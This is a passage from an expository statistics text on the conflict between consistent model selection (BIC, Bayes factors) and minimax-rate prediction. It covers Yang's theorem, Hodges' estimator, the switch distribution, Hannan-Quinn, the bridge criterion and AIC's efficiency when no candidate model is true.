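$$L = \exp\!\left(cz - \tfrac12 c^2\right).$$

When μ = 0, z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size, so the distribution of L does not depend on n. The average of L² is exp(c²). Let A be the event that the rule selects the large model. We can calculate its probability under the mean c/√n by weighting the zero-mean samples by L, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

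$$P_{c/\sqrt n}(A) = \mathbb{E}_0[L\,\mathbf 1_A] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0[L^2]\;P_0(A)} = e^{c^2/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}.$$

The right-hand side tends to zero because c is fixed. Any sequence of events whose probability vanishes under the first distribution also has vanishing probability under the second, a property statisticians call *contiguity*. A rule that selects the small model with probability tending to one at μ = 0 must therefore do so at μ = c/√n as well.

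Each time it does so, the squared error is c²/n. This gives

$$nR\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\sqrt n}\right) \ge c^2\left(1 - e^{c^2/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}\right) \to c^2.$$

The largest risk over all means is at least the risk at c/√n. In the limit, n times the largest risk is therefore at least c² for every c, so it tends to infinity.

In *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, Casella and Consonni (2018) object to this kind of proof because the limit for any fixed c is the finite number c². They conclude that contiguity has little bearing on the conflict. They are right about the limit, but the conclusion does not follow, because the worst case at each n covers every value of c. For example, the limit is 121 when c = 11, so nR exceeds 100 somewhere once εₙ is small enough.

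Yang's own proof instead uses the most powerful test, and the same reasoning gives a bound at a fixed sample size. Suppose a rule wrongly selects the large model with probability ε when μ = 0, and let h be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. No rule with this error rate can detect a positive mean more often than the test that selects the large model when z > h. If the true mean is h standard errors, that test misses it half the time, so every rule with this error rate has an nR of at least h²/2 at that mean.

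This bound is 2.7 for a rule that makes the mistake in 1% of samples, 4.8 for one in a thousand and 11.3 for one in a million. It applies to any rule and any n. The large-sample theorem follows because consistency forces ε towards zero and h towards infinity. (For the proof itself, Yang uses a mean half as large as h. A misprint in the published version puts the factor of 2 in the wrong place, as Casella and Consonni note.)

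### Averaging the models does not avoid the problem

Yang proved that Bayesian model averaging cannot be minimax-rate optimal for regression either, even though it combines both models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one.

In our example with a fixed prior, the posterior probability of the large model tends to zero when μ = 0. By the contiguity argument, it must also tend to zero when μ = c/√n. The averaged estimate is roughly x̄ times that probability, so it is too close to zero, and n times its squared error again approaches c².

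For example, suppose 10,000 measurements average 0.02, two standard errors above zero. With weights calculated from BIC, the large model gets a probability of 7% and the averaged estimate is 0.0014. If the true mean is 0.02, n times the squared error is 3.5, compared with an average of 1 for an analyst who always uses x̄. Averaging can still be useful in practice, but it does not fix the worst-case error if the weights identify the true model.

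### Hodges' estimator

The same conflict appeared in another part of statistics in the early 1950s, when Joseph Hodges constructed an estimator of a normal mean that equals the sample mean x̄ if |x̄| is above n^(−1/4) and zero otherwise, where n is the sample size. For large n, the estimator is almost always exactly right if the true mean is zero, and it eventually behaves like x̄ for any other fixed mean. In the limit it therefore looks as good as x̄ everywhere and better at zero, a property statisticians call *superefficiency*.

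At any finite sample size, the estimator does very badly near its cut-off. If the true mean is n^(−1/4), then nR is 5.5 with 100 measurements, 50.5 with 10,000 and 500.5 with a million. Selecting a model by BIC and then estimating the mean gives the same kind of estimator with a lower cut-off, √(ln n / n), so its worst-case nR grows more slowly.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, showed that every sparse estimator has the problem. An estimator is *sparse* if, with probability tending to one, it sets every truly zero coefficient to exactly zero. Selecting variables with any consistent rule and then fitting the regression gives such an estimator. For any non-negative loss function of the scaled error √n(estimate − truth), the worst-case expected loss of a sparse estimator tends to the largest value the function can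 take. The theorem covers linear regression with a fixed number of variables, and the errors need not be normal.

That includes losses with an upper limit. Suppose we count an estimate as a failure if it misses the true mean by more than two standard errors. The sample average fails in about 5% of samples, whatever the number of measurements. If the true mean is just over two standard errors from zero, the estimate chosen by BIC fails in 58% of samples with 100 measurements, 87% with 10,000 and 98% with a million.

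The bad cases are also close to the simple models that sparse estimators are meant to exploit. For squared error, Leeb and Pötscher find them near any set of true coefficients that includes a zero. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for Hodges-type estimators without using contiguity.

They were responding to a claim about newer methods. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li had proposed SCAD, a form of regression that estimates coefficients and sets some of them to zero in one step. Suitably tuned, SCAD has what Fan and Li called the *oracle property*, which means that for each fixed truth, SCAD's large-sample distribution is the same as if the analyst had known in advance which coefficients are zero. Fan and Li had tested it in simulations with eight variables, five of which had coefficients of exactly zero.

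Leeb and Pötscher repeated the simulations but moved those five coefficients gradually away from zero. SCAD did well when they were zero and badly when they were a few multiples of 1/√n. At its worst, its error was about twice that of ordinary least squares when there were 60 observations and about three times when there were 960. When they tuned SCAD so that it no longer met the conditions for sparsity, its worst error was still about twice that of least squares, but the ratio stopped growing with n. AIC has a bounded worst case for the same reason. Leeb and Pötscher did not object to shrinking estimates towards zero in general, which usually helps when a model is large relative to the sample.

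Selection also affects statements of uncertainty. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that consistent selection has no effect on later inference in large samples. Suppose our example has 10,000 measurements and a true mean of 0.01. An analyst selects a model by BIC, then reports a mean of exactly zero if BIC selects the small model, or the usual 95% interval around x̄ if it selects the large one. That report never contains the true mean. BIC selects the large model only if x̄ is more than 3.03 standard errors from zero, and the interval then excludes 0.01.

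### Coins and mixtures

Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014) explain in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* that the theorem also holds for exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal, Poisson and coin-tossing models, at least when the small model is a single distribution. The theorem therefore covers the comparison between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. They suspect that it also holds when the small model has parameters of its own.

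They derive a bound that shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the large model is true. The risk after selection is at most twice the risk of always using the large model, plus the probability of selecting the small model times the squared distance between the truth and the small model. The first term is of order 1/n. The second term stays that small only if the rule readily selects the large model when the truth is close to the small one, but such a rule will also select the large model too often when the small model is exactly true.

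The choice of squared error hardly matters. Van der Pas and Grünwald show that squared error, KL divergence and several other measures differ by at most constant factors, as long as the truth stays away from the edges of the parameter space. BIC and the Bayes factor miss the minimax rate by a factor of log n. Van der Pas and Grünwald focus on the switch distribution, which is consistent and misses the rate by much less.

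*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows that the conflict also occurs in mixture models. The small model has one parameter and is a single normal distribution with variance 1. The large model has three parameters and mixes two such distributions with different means, neither with a weight close to zero. The paper measures error by squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The minimax rate for this error is 1/n here.

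They prove that a criterion like AIC, with a large enough constant penalty for each parameter, attains this rate. They also prove that if n times the difference between the two models' penalties per observation tends to infinity, the worst-case risk is at least a constant times that difference. For BIC the difference is (ln n)/n, so its worst-case risk again exceeds the rate by a factor of at least order ln n.

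Nguyen and Nguyen also argue that every consistent rule must have a growing penalty of this kind, but their argument requires the error rates to shrink at the same speed for all mixtures. No rule can achieve this, because the two components can be arbitrarily close together.

The contiguity proof avoids this assumption. Take an equal mixture of normal distributions with means s and −s, where s = c/n^(1/4). Compared with a single normal distribution centred on zero, the average squared density ratio for the whole sample is

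$$\cosh(s^2)^n \le e^{n s^4/2} = e^{c^4/2}.$$

This bound does not depend on n, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step works as before. A rule that chooses one component with probability tending to 1 when there is only one must also do so for this mixture. But every normal distribution with variance 1 is at a squared Hellinger distance of at least about c⁴/(16n) from the mixture. Since c can be as large as we like, n times the worst-case risk tends to infinity for every consistent rule. The distance between the two means can be of order n^(−1/4), instead of n^(−1/2) as in the earlier proof, because an equal mixture of two nearby normal distributions is very close to a single normal distribution.

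### Is it fair to let the worst truth change with n?

Casella and Consonni accept Yang's theorem but argue that the means responsible for it are "extreme, even pathological", and that statisticians should ignore them when judging selection rules. The sequence of means in Yang's proof shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. For such a sequence, some test can distinguish the mean from zero with both error rates tending to zero, so theorists normally consider the sequence useless for comparing tests. The consistent rule fails only because each mean is below the rule's cut-off. If the means exceed the cut-off by any fixed percentage, the rule detects them almost every time. If such means are excluded, a rule can be consistent and also attain the minimax rate.

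The sequence lists, for each sample size, the fixed mean that gives the worst-case risk. This objection misreads it as a single truth that changes as the data come in. An analyst has one data set of one size, and the worst-case risk at that size comes from one fixed mean. A fixed mean also has a range of sample sizes in which the large model forecasts better but BIC is more likely to select the small one. If μ = 0.1, this range runs from 100 to about 650 measurements. If μ = 0.01, it runs from 10,000 to about 117,000.

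Such means can also arise from ordinary study design. Researchers often choose a sample size that gives them an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the effect is as large as they expect. If it is, the true mean is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and in a study that needs 10,000 measurements, BIC will select the no-effect model 59% of the time.

The analyst also cannot safely ignore the difficult means without knowing in advance that μ is not one of them, and the analyst does not know this. Which means are difficult depends on the rule. With 10,000 measurements, they are around 0.03 for BIC and around 0.1 for Hodges' estimator, although BIC easily detects a mean of 0.1. Leeb and Pötscher quote Jaroslav Hájek's warning that limits which are not uniform may have features "not even approximately true for any finite n".

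Casella and Consonni's position is stronger if they mean that the worst case should not be the only consideration. Suppose an analyst gives μ a probability of one half of being exactly zero, and otherwise expects it to follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 measurements, the average of nR over this prior is 0.55 for BIC, 0.79 for AIC and 1 for always using the large model. BIC forecasts best on average for this analyst because it does well when μ is zero. If the analyst gives no special probability to zero, the averages are 1.07, 1.01 and 1, so selecting a model by either rule increases the average error.

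The added loss is also small in absolute terms. With 10,000 measurements, using BIC adds at worst about 0.00026 to the expected log loss of one forecast, compared with an unavoidable loss of about 1.42. Over another 10,000 forecasts, the added loss totals 2.6, compared with 0.5 for an analyst who always estimates the mean.

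## Procedures that come close to both goals

By Yang's theorem, the worst-case risk of a consistent rule must exceed the minimax rate by a factor that grows without limit as the number of measurements, n, increases, but the factor can grow very slowly. It is about ln n for BIC and the Bayes factor. Other consistent procedures reduce it to about ln ln n, which is 2.2 for 10,000 measurements and 2.6 for a million. Another group of methods combines consistency with asymptotic efficiency but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

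### Why Bayesian averaging changes models late

Much of the Bayes factor's loss comes from its delay in switching to the better predictor, as a comparison of two models for the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* shows. Van Erven and colleagues gave both models uniform priors and measured their log loss in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. After about 100,000 characters, the model that predicts each character from the previous one had a total loss about 40,000 bits lower than the model that uses the previous two. The two-character model predicted better from then on, but it caught up only at about character 310,000, after gaining an average of about 0.19 bits per character.

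The two-character model predicts poorly at first because it has many more probabilities to estimate. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, it has 212,400 free probabilities, compared with 3,540 for the one-character model.

In Bayesian model averaging with equal prior probabilities, the ratio of the two models' weights depends only on their total losses in bits, $L_1$ for the one-character model and $L_2$ for the two-character model:

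$$\frac{w(2\mid x^n)}{w(1\mid x^n)} = 2^{-(L_2-L_1)}.$$

At character 100,000, this ratio is about 2 to the power −40,000. Each further character multiplies it by about 1.14 on average, so the two-character model has almost no influence on the forecast for another 210,000 characters, a delay called the catch-up phenomenon.

Averaging's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better single model. But switching from the one-character model to the two-character model after the first 100,000 characters would have given a total loss about 40,000 bits lower than averaging did.

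### A prior on sequences of models

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij designed the *switch distribution* to remove this delay. It puts a prior on sequences of models, such as "use model 1 up to observation 500 and model 3 from then on", rather than on individual models as in Bayesian averaging. It then averages the forecasts of all these sequences by Bayes' rule.

Van der Pas and Grünwald give a simpler version for two nested models. Let p₀ and p₁ be the marginal likelihoods of the small and large models, and let π(t) be the prior probability of changing to the large model at observation t. Then

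$$p_{\mathrm{sw}}(x^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \pi(t)\; p_0(x^{t-1})\; p_1(x_t,\dots,x_n \mid x^{t-1}).$$

When t is greater than n, the change has not happened yet and the term is π(t)p₀(xⁿ). The rule selects the large model if $p_{\mathrm{sw}}$ is greater than p₀. It is enough to allow changes at observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with π(2ⁱ) = 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)).

Dividing by p₀ shows how this differs from a Bayes factor. If $B_m$ is the Bayes factor in favour of the large model after m observations, then

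$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{sw}}(x^n)}{p_0(x^n)} = \sum_{t\le n} \pi(t)\,\frac{B_n}{B_{t-1}} + \sum_{t>n}\pi(t).$$

The term for t = 1 contains the ordinary Bayes factor, because B₀ = 1. In the later terms, dividing by $B_{t-1}$ removes the large model's early losses from its score. The large model still learns from the early observations, but the small model forecasts them.

If the running average of 10,000 measurements with standard deviation 1 stays at 0.028, it ends 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for the mean, the Bayes factor favours the zero-mean model over the larger model, which leaves the mean free, by about 2 to 1. Switching from the zero-mean model to the larger one at measurement 1,024 gives a ratio of 10.8 to 1 over using the zero-mean model throughout. The weighted sum of these ratios over all switch times is 1.23, which is above 1, so the switch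 rule selects the larger model. With this many measurements and a steady running average, its cut-off is about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 3.0 for the Bayes factor.

The better forecaster can change even when the source of the data stays the same, because the large model needs time to learn its parameters. Using this prior therefore doesn't require believing that the source changes at observation t. Allowing for a change also adds little to the total loss. In the novel, a change at character 131,072 has prior probability 1/342, which adds 8.4 bits.

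Van Erven and colleagues give an algorithm that handles more than two models and any number of changes. It runs in time proportional to the number of observations times the number of models. For each model, it keeps an "open" weight for sequences that will change models again and a "settled" weight for those that will not.

1. Choose a number θ between 0 and 1 and a prior probability for each model. Multiply each model's prior probability by θ to get its open weight and by 1 − θ to get its settled weight.
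2. Forecast the next observation by averaging the models' forecasts in proportion to their total weights.
3. When the observation arrives, multiply both of each model's weights by the probability that the model gave to it.
4. Move a fraction of every open weight into a common pool. After n observations, the fraction can be about 1/n.
5. Divide the pool among the models according to their prior probabilities. Add a fraction θ of each model's share to its open weight and the rest to its settled weight.
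6. Go back to step 2. To select a model at any point, take the one with the largest total weight.

The algorithm resembles Fixed Share, an older method for following whichever of several forecasters is currently best. Fixed Share has no settled weights, so it never commits to one forecaster. Settled weights let the switch distribution stay with the true model, which the consistency proof requires.

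### What the theory guarantees

Van Erven and colleagues prove that if one of the candidate models is true, the switch distribution's posterior probability for that model tends to one. The proof requires conditions only slightly stronger than those for the Bayes factor, and the result can fail only for a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. They also prove that, on any data, the switch distribution's total loss exceeds that of Bayesian averaging by at most a constant, which is one bit if θ is 1/2.

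Their results on forecasting concern *cumulative risk*, the sum of the expected errors of all the forecasts up to n. The clearest case is a histogram with equal bins, used to estimate a density on the interval from 0 to 1 that stays between two positive bounds and has a bounded slope. The best possible worst-case cumulative risk then grows like n^(1/3), and the switch distribution attains this rate. Earlier work suggests that Bayesian averaging is slower by a factor of (ln n)^(2/3), although van Erven and colleagues have no formal proof.

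A much simpler rule, which always uses about n^(1/3) bins for n observations, also attains the best rate, but it isn't consistent. If the density is flat, the correct number of bins is one. The switch distribution settles on that number, but the simpler rule uses 10 bins for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million.

The proof compares the switch distribution with a forecaster who knows the truth and changes the number of bins only about ln n times. Each change adds at most about ln n to the loss, so the total extra loss is of order (ln n)². This is eventually negligible next to n^(1/3), but if we ignore constants, n^(1/3) overtakes it only at about 24 million observations.

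Van Erven and colleagues prove similar results for density estimation with exponential families, and for regression under restrictive conditions on the explanatory variables. If a model with finitely many parameters is true, they show only that the switch distribution does nearly as well as the best forecaster who moves through the models in order of size. They think such a forecaster probably attains the minimax rate, but they do not prove it.

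### Why this is compatible with Yang's theorem

Yang's theorem is about the error after exactly n observations, whereas cumulative risk adds up the errors at every sample size up to n. Suppose the true mean of our normal measurements is 0.03. After 10,000 measurements, the small model adds 0.00045 to the expected loss of the next forecast, nine times as much as the large model adds. But over the first 10,000 forecasts, the small model adds 4.5 and the large model about 4.9, because the large model's forecasts were poor when there were few data. A rule that wrongly keeps the small model therefore does well on cumulative risk despite doing badly by Yang's measure.

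In this two-model problem, ordinary Bayesian averaging also attains the best cumulative rate, ln n, because its total loss is at most one bit above the large model's. The cumulative criterion therefore doesn't distinguish the methods here, though it can in the histogram problem. Van Erven and colleagues suspected that summing the losses explains why their results and Yang's can both be true, but they had no proof.

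Van der Pas and Grünwald later studied the switch rule's error at a single sample size n. For two nested exponential families, they proved that its worst-case risk is at most of order (ln ln n)/n, compared with (ln n)/n for the Bayes factor and a minimax rate of 1/n.

The factor ln ln n comes from the prior on the time of the change. The ordinary Bayes factor includes a penalty of about ½ ln n for estimating one parameter from scratch. If the change comes at observation n/4, the large model has already been fitted to the first n/4 observations, and estimating the parameter over the rest adds a penalty of only about ½ ln 4. The prior adds a penalty for specifying when the change occurs. The candidate times are powers of two, and there are only about log₂ n of them up to n, so this penalty is of order ln ln n.

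Van der Pas and Grünwald describe a consistent rule that does even better, missing the minimax rate by a factor of only ln ln ln n. However, it lacks *strong consistency*, which requires that from some sample size onwards the rule never selects a wrong model. No strongly consistent rule can converge faster than (ln ln n)/n.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Researchers often check their results as the data come in and stop once the evidence seems strong enough. In a survey cited by van der Pas and Grünwald, about 55% of psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. With an ordinary test, this *optional stopping* raises the chance of a false positive.

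The switch distribution can prevent this if the small model is a single distribution, such as a fair coin. When the coin is fair, the ratio of $p_{\mathrm{sw}}$ to p₀ starts at 1, and its expected value after the next toss always equals its current value. The probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20. This also bounds the probability that a researcher who rejects the fair coin only when the ratio reaches 20 will wrongly reject it, whatever the reason for stopping.

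The usual selection cut-off of 1 gives no such protection. The Bayes factor has the same guarantee as the switch ratio, but an effect must be larger for the Bayes factor to detect it reliably. AIC has no such guarantee. If a researcher keeps collecting data from a fair coin, AIC will eventually select the unknown-bias model, even with a stricter fixed cut-off.

The guarantee can fail when the small model has unknown parameters. Van der Pas and Grünwald simulated 1,000 data sets of up to 10,000 observations with a cut-off of 20. When the small model was a single normal distribution, it was wrongly rejected in about 1.5% of data sets. They then used a small model with an unknown mean and a large one with an unknown mean and variance. With a true mean of 35, which is 3.5 prior standard deviations from the centre of the prior, the rate rose to 15%. They recommend fairly flat but proper priors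 in such cases.

Another drawback is that the switch ratio depends on the order of the data, because it contains $B_{t-1}$. This dependence is natural for a time series, but for survey responses in no particular order, two analysts who sort the same file differently can select different models.

### Were the models or priors simply bad?

Some subjective Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the catch-up phenomenon was a case of "garbage in, garbage out". In their view, people should use Bayesian averaging if they believe the models and priors, and otherwise replace them.

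There is a mathematical reason to take this objection seriously. Let P be the distribution that Bayesian averaging assigns to the data, and let Q be any rival. If the data really come from P, then

$$P\big(Q\text{'s total loss is at least } k \text{ bits lower}\big) \le 2^{-k}.$$

The expected value of the ratio q(xⁿ)/p(xⁿ) under P is at most 1, so the probability that the ratio reaches 2ᵏ, a lead of k bits for q, is at most 2⁻ᵏ. On the novel, the switch distribution beat Bayesian averaging by about 40,000 bits. Under the averaged model, the probability of a lead that large is at most about 2 to the power −40,000, so a Bayesian who believed these priors should have been almost certain it would not happen.

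Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable when someone can find them, but reply that a correct prior may be impossible to obtain and that people often have to work with wrong models. A practitioner in a hurry would rather make the best use of the available models than begin a search that may never end.

The objectors are right that the 40,000 bits show something wrong with the models or priors. A fairly obvious remedy in this example is a prior that centres the two-character model's probabilities on those of the one-character model, so that the two-character model starts with much better forecasts. But finding such a remedy depends on knowing the problem well, and the switch distribution is useful when the analyst doesn't have one.

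A related objection is that if no finite model is true, the analyst should use a *nonparametric* prior, which allows for infinitely many parameters. Van Erven and colleagues accept this but ask which prior to use, since some nonparametric priors make Bayesian inference inconsistent. They suggest viewing the switch distribution itself as a special nonparametric prior.

### The Hannan-Quinn criterion

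Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn proposed a much simpler compromise in 1979. Their criterion replaces BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter with 2c ln ln n, where c is a constant greater than 1. Ding and colleagues explain that a penalty of 2 ln ln n or less would lose strong consistency, so Hannan and Quinn's is about the smallest that keeps it. Van der Pas and Grünwald report that the criterion's worst-case risk is also of order (ln ln n)/n for nested exponential families.

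The table applies the criterion to our normal mean with c = 1.05, the value used in their simulations. As before, nR is n times the expected squared error after selection, and always estimating the mean gives an nR of 1.

| Measurements | Hannan-Quinn: selects a useless mean | Hannan-Quinn: largest nR | BIC: selects a useless mean | BIC: largest nR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3% | 2.2 | 3.2% | 2.8 |
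| 10,000 | 3.1% | 2.8 | 0.24% | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 3.3 | 0.02% | 7.7 |

For AIC, the corresponding figures are 15.7% and 1.65 at every sample size. Hannan-Quinn has a much smaller worst case than BIC in large samples, but its error rate falls so slowly that its consistency has little practical value. With a million measurements, it still includes a useless parameter in about one sample in 50.

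Hannan-Quinn needs only the maximised likelihoods, and its result does not depend on the order of independent observations. The switch distribution is better when the analyst wants an exact bound under optional stopping, or when the candidates are forecasting programs with no likelihood to maximise.

### Why consistency and efficiency can go together

For a fixed truth that some candidate model contains, a consistent rule eventually selects the smallest such model. That model is then normally the best forecaster, and the rule is also efficient. If no candidate contains the truth, there is no true model to select, so consistency imposes no requirement and the rule can behave like AIC.

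A rule can therefore have both properties if it eventually identifies which case applies. When the truth is fixed, the data available for this grow without limit. The minimax criterion removes this advantage because the worst-case truth can change with the sample size n.

BIC is efficient in the first case and AIC in the second. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015), in *Bridging AIC and BIC*, introduced a *bridge criterion* intended to be efficient in both. They designed it for autoregressive models, which have a natural order. The analyst first uses AIC to choose the number of past values, then considers only models of that size or smaller. Among these, the criterion selects the size L that minimises minus twice the maximised log likelihood plus

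$$2M\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1L\right),$$

where M grows slowly with n.

With 1,000 observations and M = 6, the criterion adds a penalty of 12 for the first parameter, 6 for the second, 4 for the third and 2 for the sixth. BIC adds 6.9 for each parameter and AIC adds 2. If the true model has a fixed size, the penalty for one extra parameter grows with M, so the criterion eventually excludes that parameter. If no finite model is true, the best size grows with n, and the penalty for each additional parameter is small at that size. The selected size then approaches AIC's choice.

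Ding and colleagues compared the three criteria on simulated series of 500 observations, with 100 series of each kind. The table gives the error of the best candidate divided by the error of the selected model, so 1 is a perfect score.

| How the series arose | AIC | Bridge | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its last 3 values | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| From a process that no finite number of past values describes | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
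| From its last 10 values | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The bridge criterion was close to the better of AIC and BIC each time. In the last row, AIC did better than BIC because 500 observations were too few for the true model to forecast best.

The main difficulty with this criterion is choosing M. In the original version, M was the size of the largest candidate, and the proof of efficiency required a list that stopped just short of the best size, which nobody knows in advance. Using AIC first avoids this, but M must still grow faster than ln ln n and stay below a fraction of L\*/ln L\*, where L\* is the best size at that n. For some common series, L\* grows only like ln n. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, M would then have to lie between about 2.6 and 5.3. The 2018 overview suggests replacing 2M with n^(2/3). For a million observations that is 10,000, far above what the 2015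 theorem allows.

### Measuring whether one model stands out

Another approach is to find out which case the data resemble and then use AIC or BIC accordingly. Wei Liu and Yuhong Yang proposed a *parametricness index* for regression in *Parametric or nonparametric?*. It measures how much worse the selected model becomes when the analyst removes its least useful term. Let RSS be the sum of squared residuals of a model with r terms, and let σ² be the noise variance. Each model gets the score

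$$\mathrm{IC} = \mathrm{RSS} + \lambda\, r \ln(n)\, \sigma^2 - n\sigma^2 + d\sqrt n\,\ln(n)\,\sigma^2,$$

where λ and d are constants that the analyst chooses. The index is the smallest score among the models with one term fewer, divided by the score of the selected model. Subtracting nσ² matters because the noise would otherwise dominate both scores and keep their ratio close to 1.

The formula becomes simpler if λ = 1, d = 0 and the selected model supplies the estimate of σ². If t is the t-statistic of the weakest term, its estimate divided by its standard error, then

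$$\mathrm{PI} = 1 + \frac{t^2-\ln n}{r(\ln n - 1)}.$$

For a model with three terms and 1,000 observations, the index is 6.3 if the weakest term has a t-statistic of 10, and 1.1 if it has a t-statistic of 3.

When a fixed finite model is true, t² grows in proportion to n and the index goes to infinity. When none is true, the selected model keeps gaining terms that are barely worth including, and the index typically tends to 1. Liu and Yang therefore suggest using BIC when the index is well above 1 and AIC when it is close to 1. They prove that the resulting estimator is asymptotically efficient in both cases. The proof assumes that leaving out any term of the true model causes an error large enough to detect.

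The index does not show whether a model is literally true. It can be close to 1 when the true model has many small coefficients, and it can be high when the truth has infinitely many terms but only three are large. Liu and Yang do not regard this as a fault. They call the data "practically parametric" when one model stands out at the current sample size, and they accept that this classification may change with more data.

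The 2018 overview by Ding and colleagues uses a different index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the bridge criterion's choice is closer to AIC's than to BIC's. The index averaged 0.93, 0.13 and 0.35 for the three kinds of series in the table. The last average is low even though a finite model was true, but AIC was the right choice with only 500 observations.

### Letting held-out data choose between AIC and BIC

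Analysts can also use cross-validation to choose between AIC and BIC. They let each criterion select a model from part of the data, compare the two models' forecasts of the rest, and apply the more successful criterion to the full data set. Ding and colleagues report a 2015 result by Zhang and Yang that, with a suitable split, this procedure behaves in large samples like the better of the two criteria. The split needs care because the two models may forecast almost equally well, and a small test set cannot then show which is better. The models are also selected from only part of the data, and the criterion that works better at that sample size may not be the better one for the full data set.

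In 2007, Ching-Kang Ing proposed a check that needs no held-out data. If a criterion like BIC selects the same model from a much smaller part of the data as it does from all of it, the analyst uses that model. Otherwise, the analyst uses AIC. Yang proposed a similar check using many sample sizes in the same year.

The normal-mean example shows how such a check can fail. Suppose the true mean is 0.025 and there are 10,000 measurements. BIC selects the small model from the first 100 measurements about 96% of the time and from the full set about 70% of the time. The two choices usually agree on the small model, so the analyst usually trusts it, even though it is false and its expected forecasting error is more than six times that of the large model. More elaborate checks can change which true means cause this problem, but Yang's theorem implies that no consistent method can eliminate all such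 means.

### Which procedure to use

The methods in this section are for analysts who want both to find the true model and to predict well, or who cannot tell whether a small model might be true. An analyst with only one of these goals does not need a compromise between them.

- **Switch distribution:** This suits data that arrive in sequence, especially when the forecaster must issue a forecast at every step. It also suits a test of one exact hypothesis when the researcher may stop early. The theory does not cover searches over all subsets of many variables, where the number of models can grow exponentially with the sample size.
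- **Hannan-Quinn:** This is a reasonable choice for a few nested models fitted by maximum likelihood, when BIC seems too likely to miss small effects and an occasional useless parameter does little harm.
- **Bridge criterion:** This is for autoregressions, when the analyst does not know whether a finite number of past values is enough. It is worth repeating the selection with several values of M, because a choice that changes with M has little support from the theory.
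- **Parametricness index:** This is most useful as a warning after BIC has selected a regression. If the index is close to 1, the analyst should not present the selected variables as the true ones, even if the model forecasts well.
- **Cross-validation between AIC and BIC:** This needs enough data for a large test set, and it is worth the trouble only when the two criteria select models with noticeably different forecasts.

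## When none of the candidate models is true

The guarantees for BIC assume that one of the candidate models is true, and often none is. Sometimes larger candidates come closer to the truth without reaching it, as polynomials of increasing degree do when the true curve is not a polynomial. The model AIC selects then predicts about as well as the best candidate. In other problems the list is short and fixed, and every model on it stays wrong by a definite amount no matter how much data is collected. Bayesian selection can then give almost all the posterior probability to a model that is no better than its rival, or favour models that predict badly.

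### A curve that needs infinitely many terms

Suppose a curve is a sum of waves of increasing frequency, where wave j has coefficient 1/j. The analyst doesn't know the coefficients but has an estimate $y_j$ of each one, with an independent normal error of variance 1/n, which is roughly what n noisy measurements of a curve provide. Model m uses the first m estimates and sets all later coefficients to zero. Every model is false because none of the true coefficients is zero.

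Chakrabarti and Ghosh (2006), in *Optimality of AIC in inference about Brownian motion*, analyse this set-up for general coefficients. Here, the expected total squared error of model m is

$$r_m = \frac mn + \sum_{j>m}\frac1{j^2}.$$

The first part of the error comes from estimating m coefficients, and the second comes from leaving out the rest. With n = 10,000, including wave j adds 0.0001 to the first part and removes 1/j² from the second, so each added wave reduces the total error up to about wave 100.

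Apart from constants, AIC minimises

$$\sum_{j=m+1}^{n} y_j^2 + \frac{2m}{n}.$$

Since $y_j^2$ averages 1/j² + 1/n, adding wave j lowers the expected score when 1/j² is above 1/n, the same condition under which it lowers the error. BIC has ln n in place of the 2, so its expected score falls only while 1/j² is above (ln n − 1)/n, which holds through wave 34. The table gives the sizes with the lowest expected scores.

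| n | Terms kept by AIC | Total squared error | Terms kept by BIC | Total squared error | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.195 | 5 | 0.231 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 | 34 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 279 | 0.0039 | 1.9 |

The selected size will differ from these in any one sample. This usually matters little for AIC, because with n = 10,000 every fixed size from 70 to 140 has an expected error within about 6% of the best.

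BIC's error relative to AIC's grows slowly but without limit as n increases. BIC selects about √(n/ln n) terms, and the terms it leaves out contribute an error of about √(ln n/n). AIC's total error is about 2/√n, so the ratio of BIC's error to AIC's is roughly √(ln n)/2.

### Why AIC keeps up with the best candidate

Ritei Shibata proved the general result behind this example. In *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model*, he considered time series that depend on infinitely many past values. He found a lower bound on the prediction error after selecting a finite number of them, and showed that a rule of AIC's type attains it in large samples. In *An Optimal Selection of Regression Variables* (1981), he did the same for regressions in which the number of variables is infinite or grows with the sample. In the terms used earlier, AIC is asymptotically efficient for a fixed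 truth of this kind.

In their proof, Chakrabarti and Ghosh write AIC's score for model m as the model's actual loss, plus a random error, plus a constant that is the same for every model. Relative to the expected loss, the standard deviation of the random error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. In the example, it is about 17% of the expected loss at the best size for n = 10,000, and 5.5% for n = 1,000,000. AIC therefore minimises something very close to the loss itself, provided the best size keeps growing.

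When the best model size stays small, the random error stays as large as the differences between the models. AIC can therefore keep an unnecessary mean in 16% of samples at any sample size and still be efficient for the curve. Chakrabarti and Ghosh describe an intermediate case in which the only non-zero coefficient equals 1/√n and AIC does not match the best candidate.

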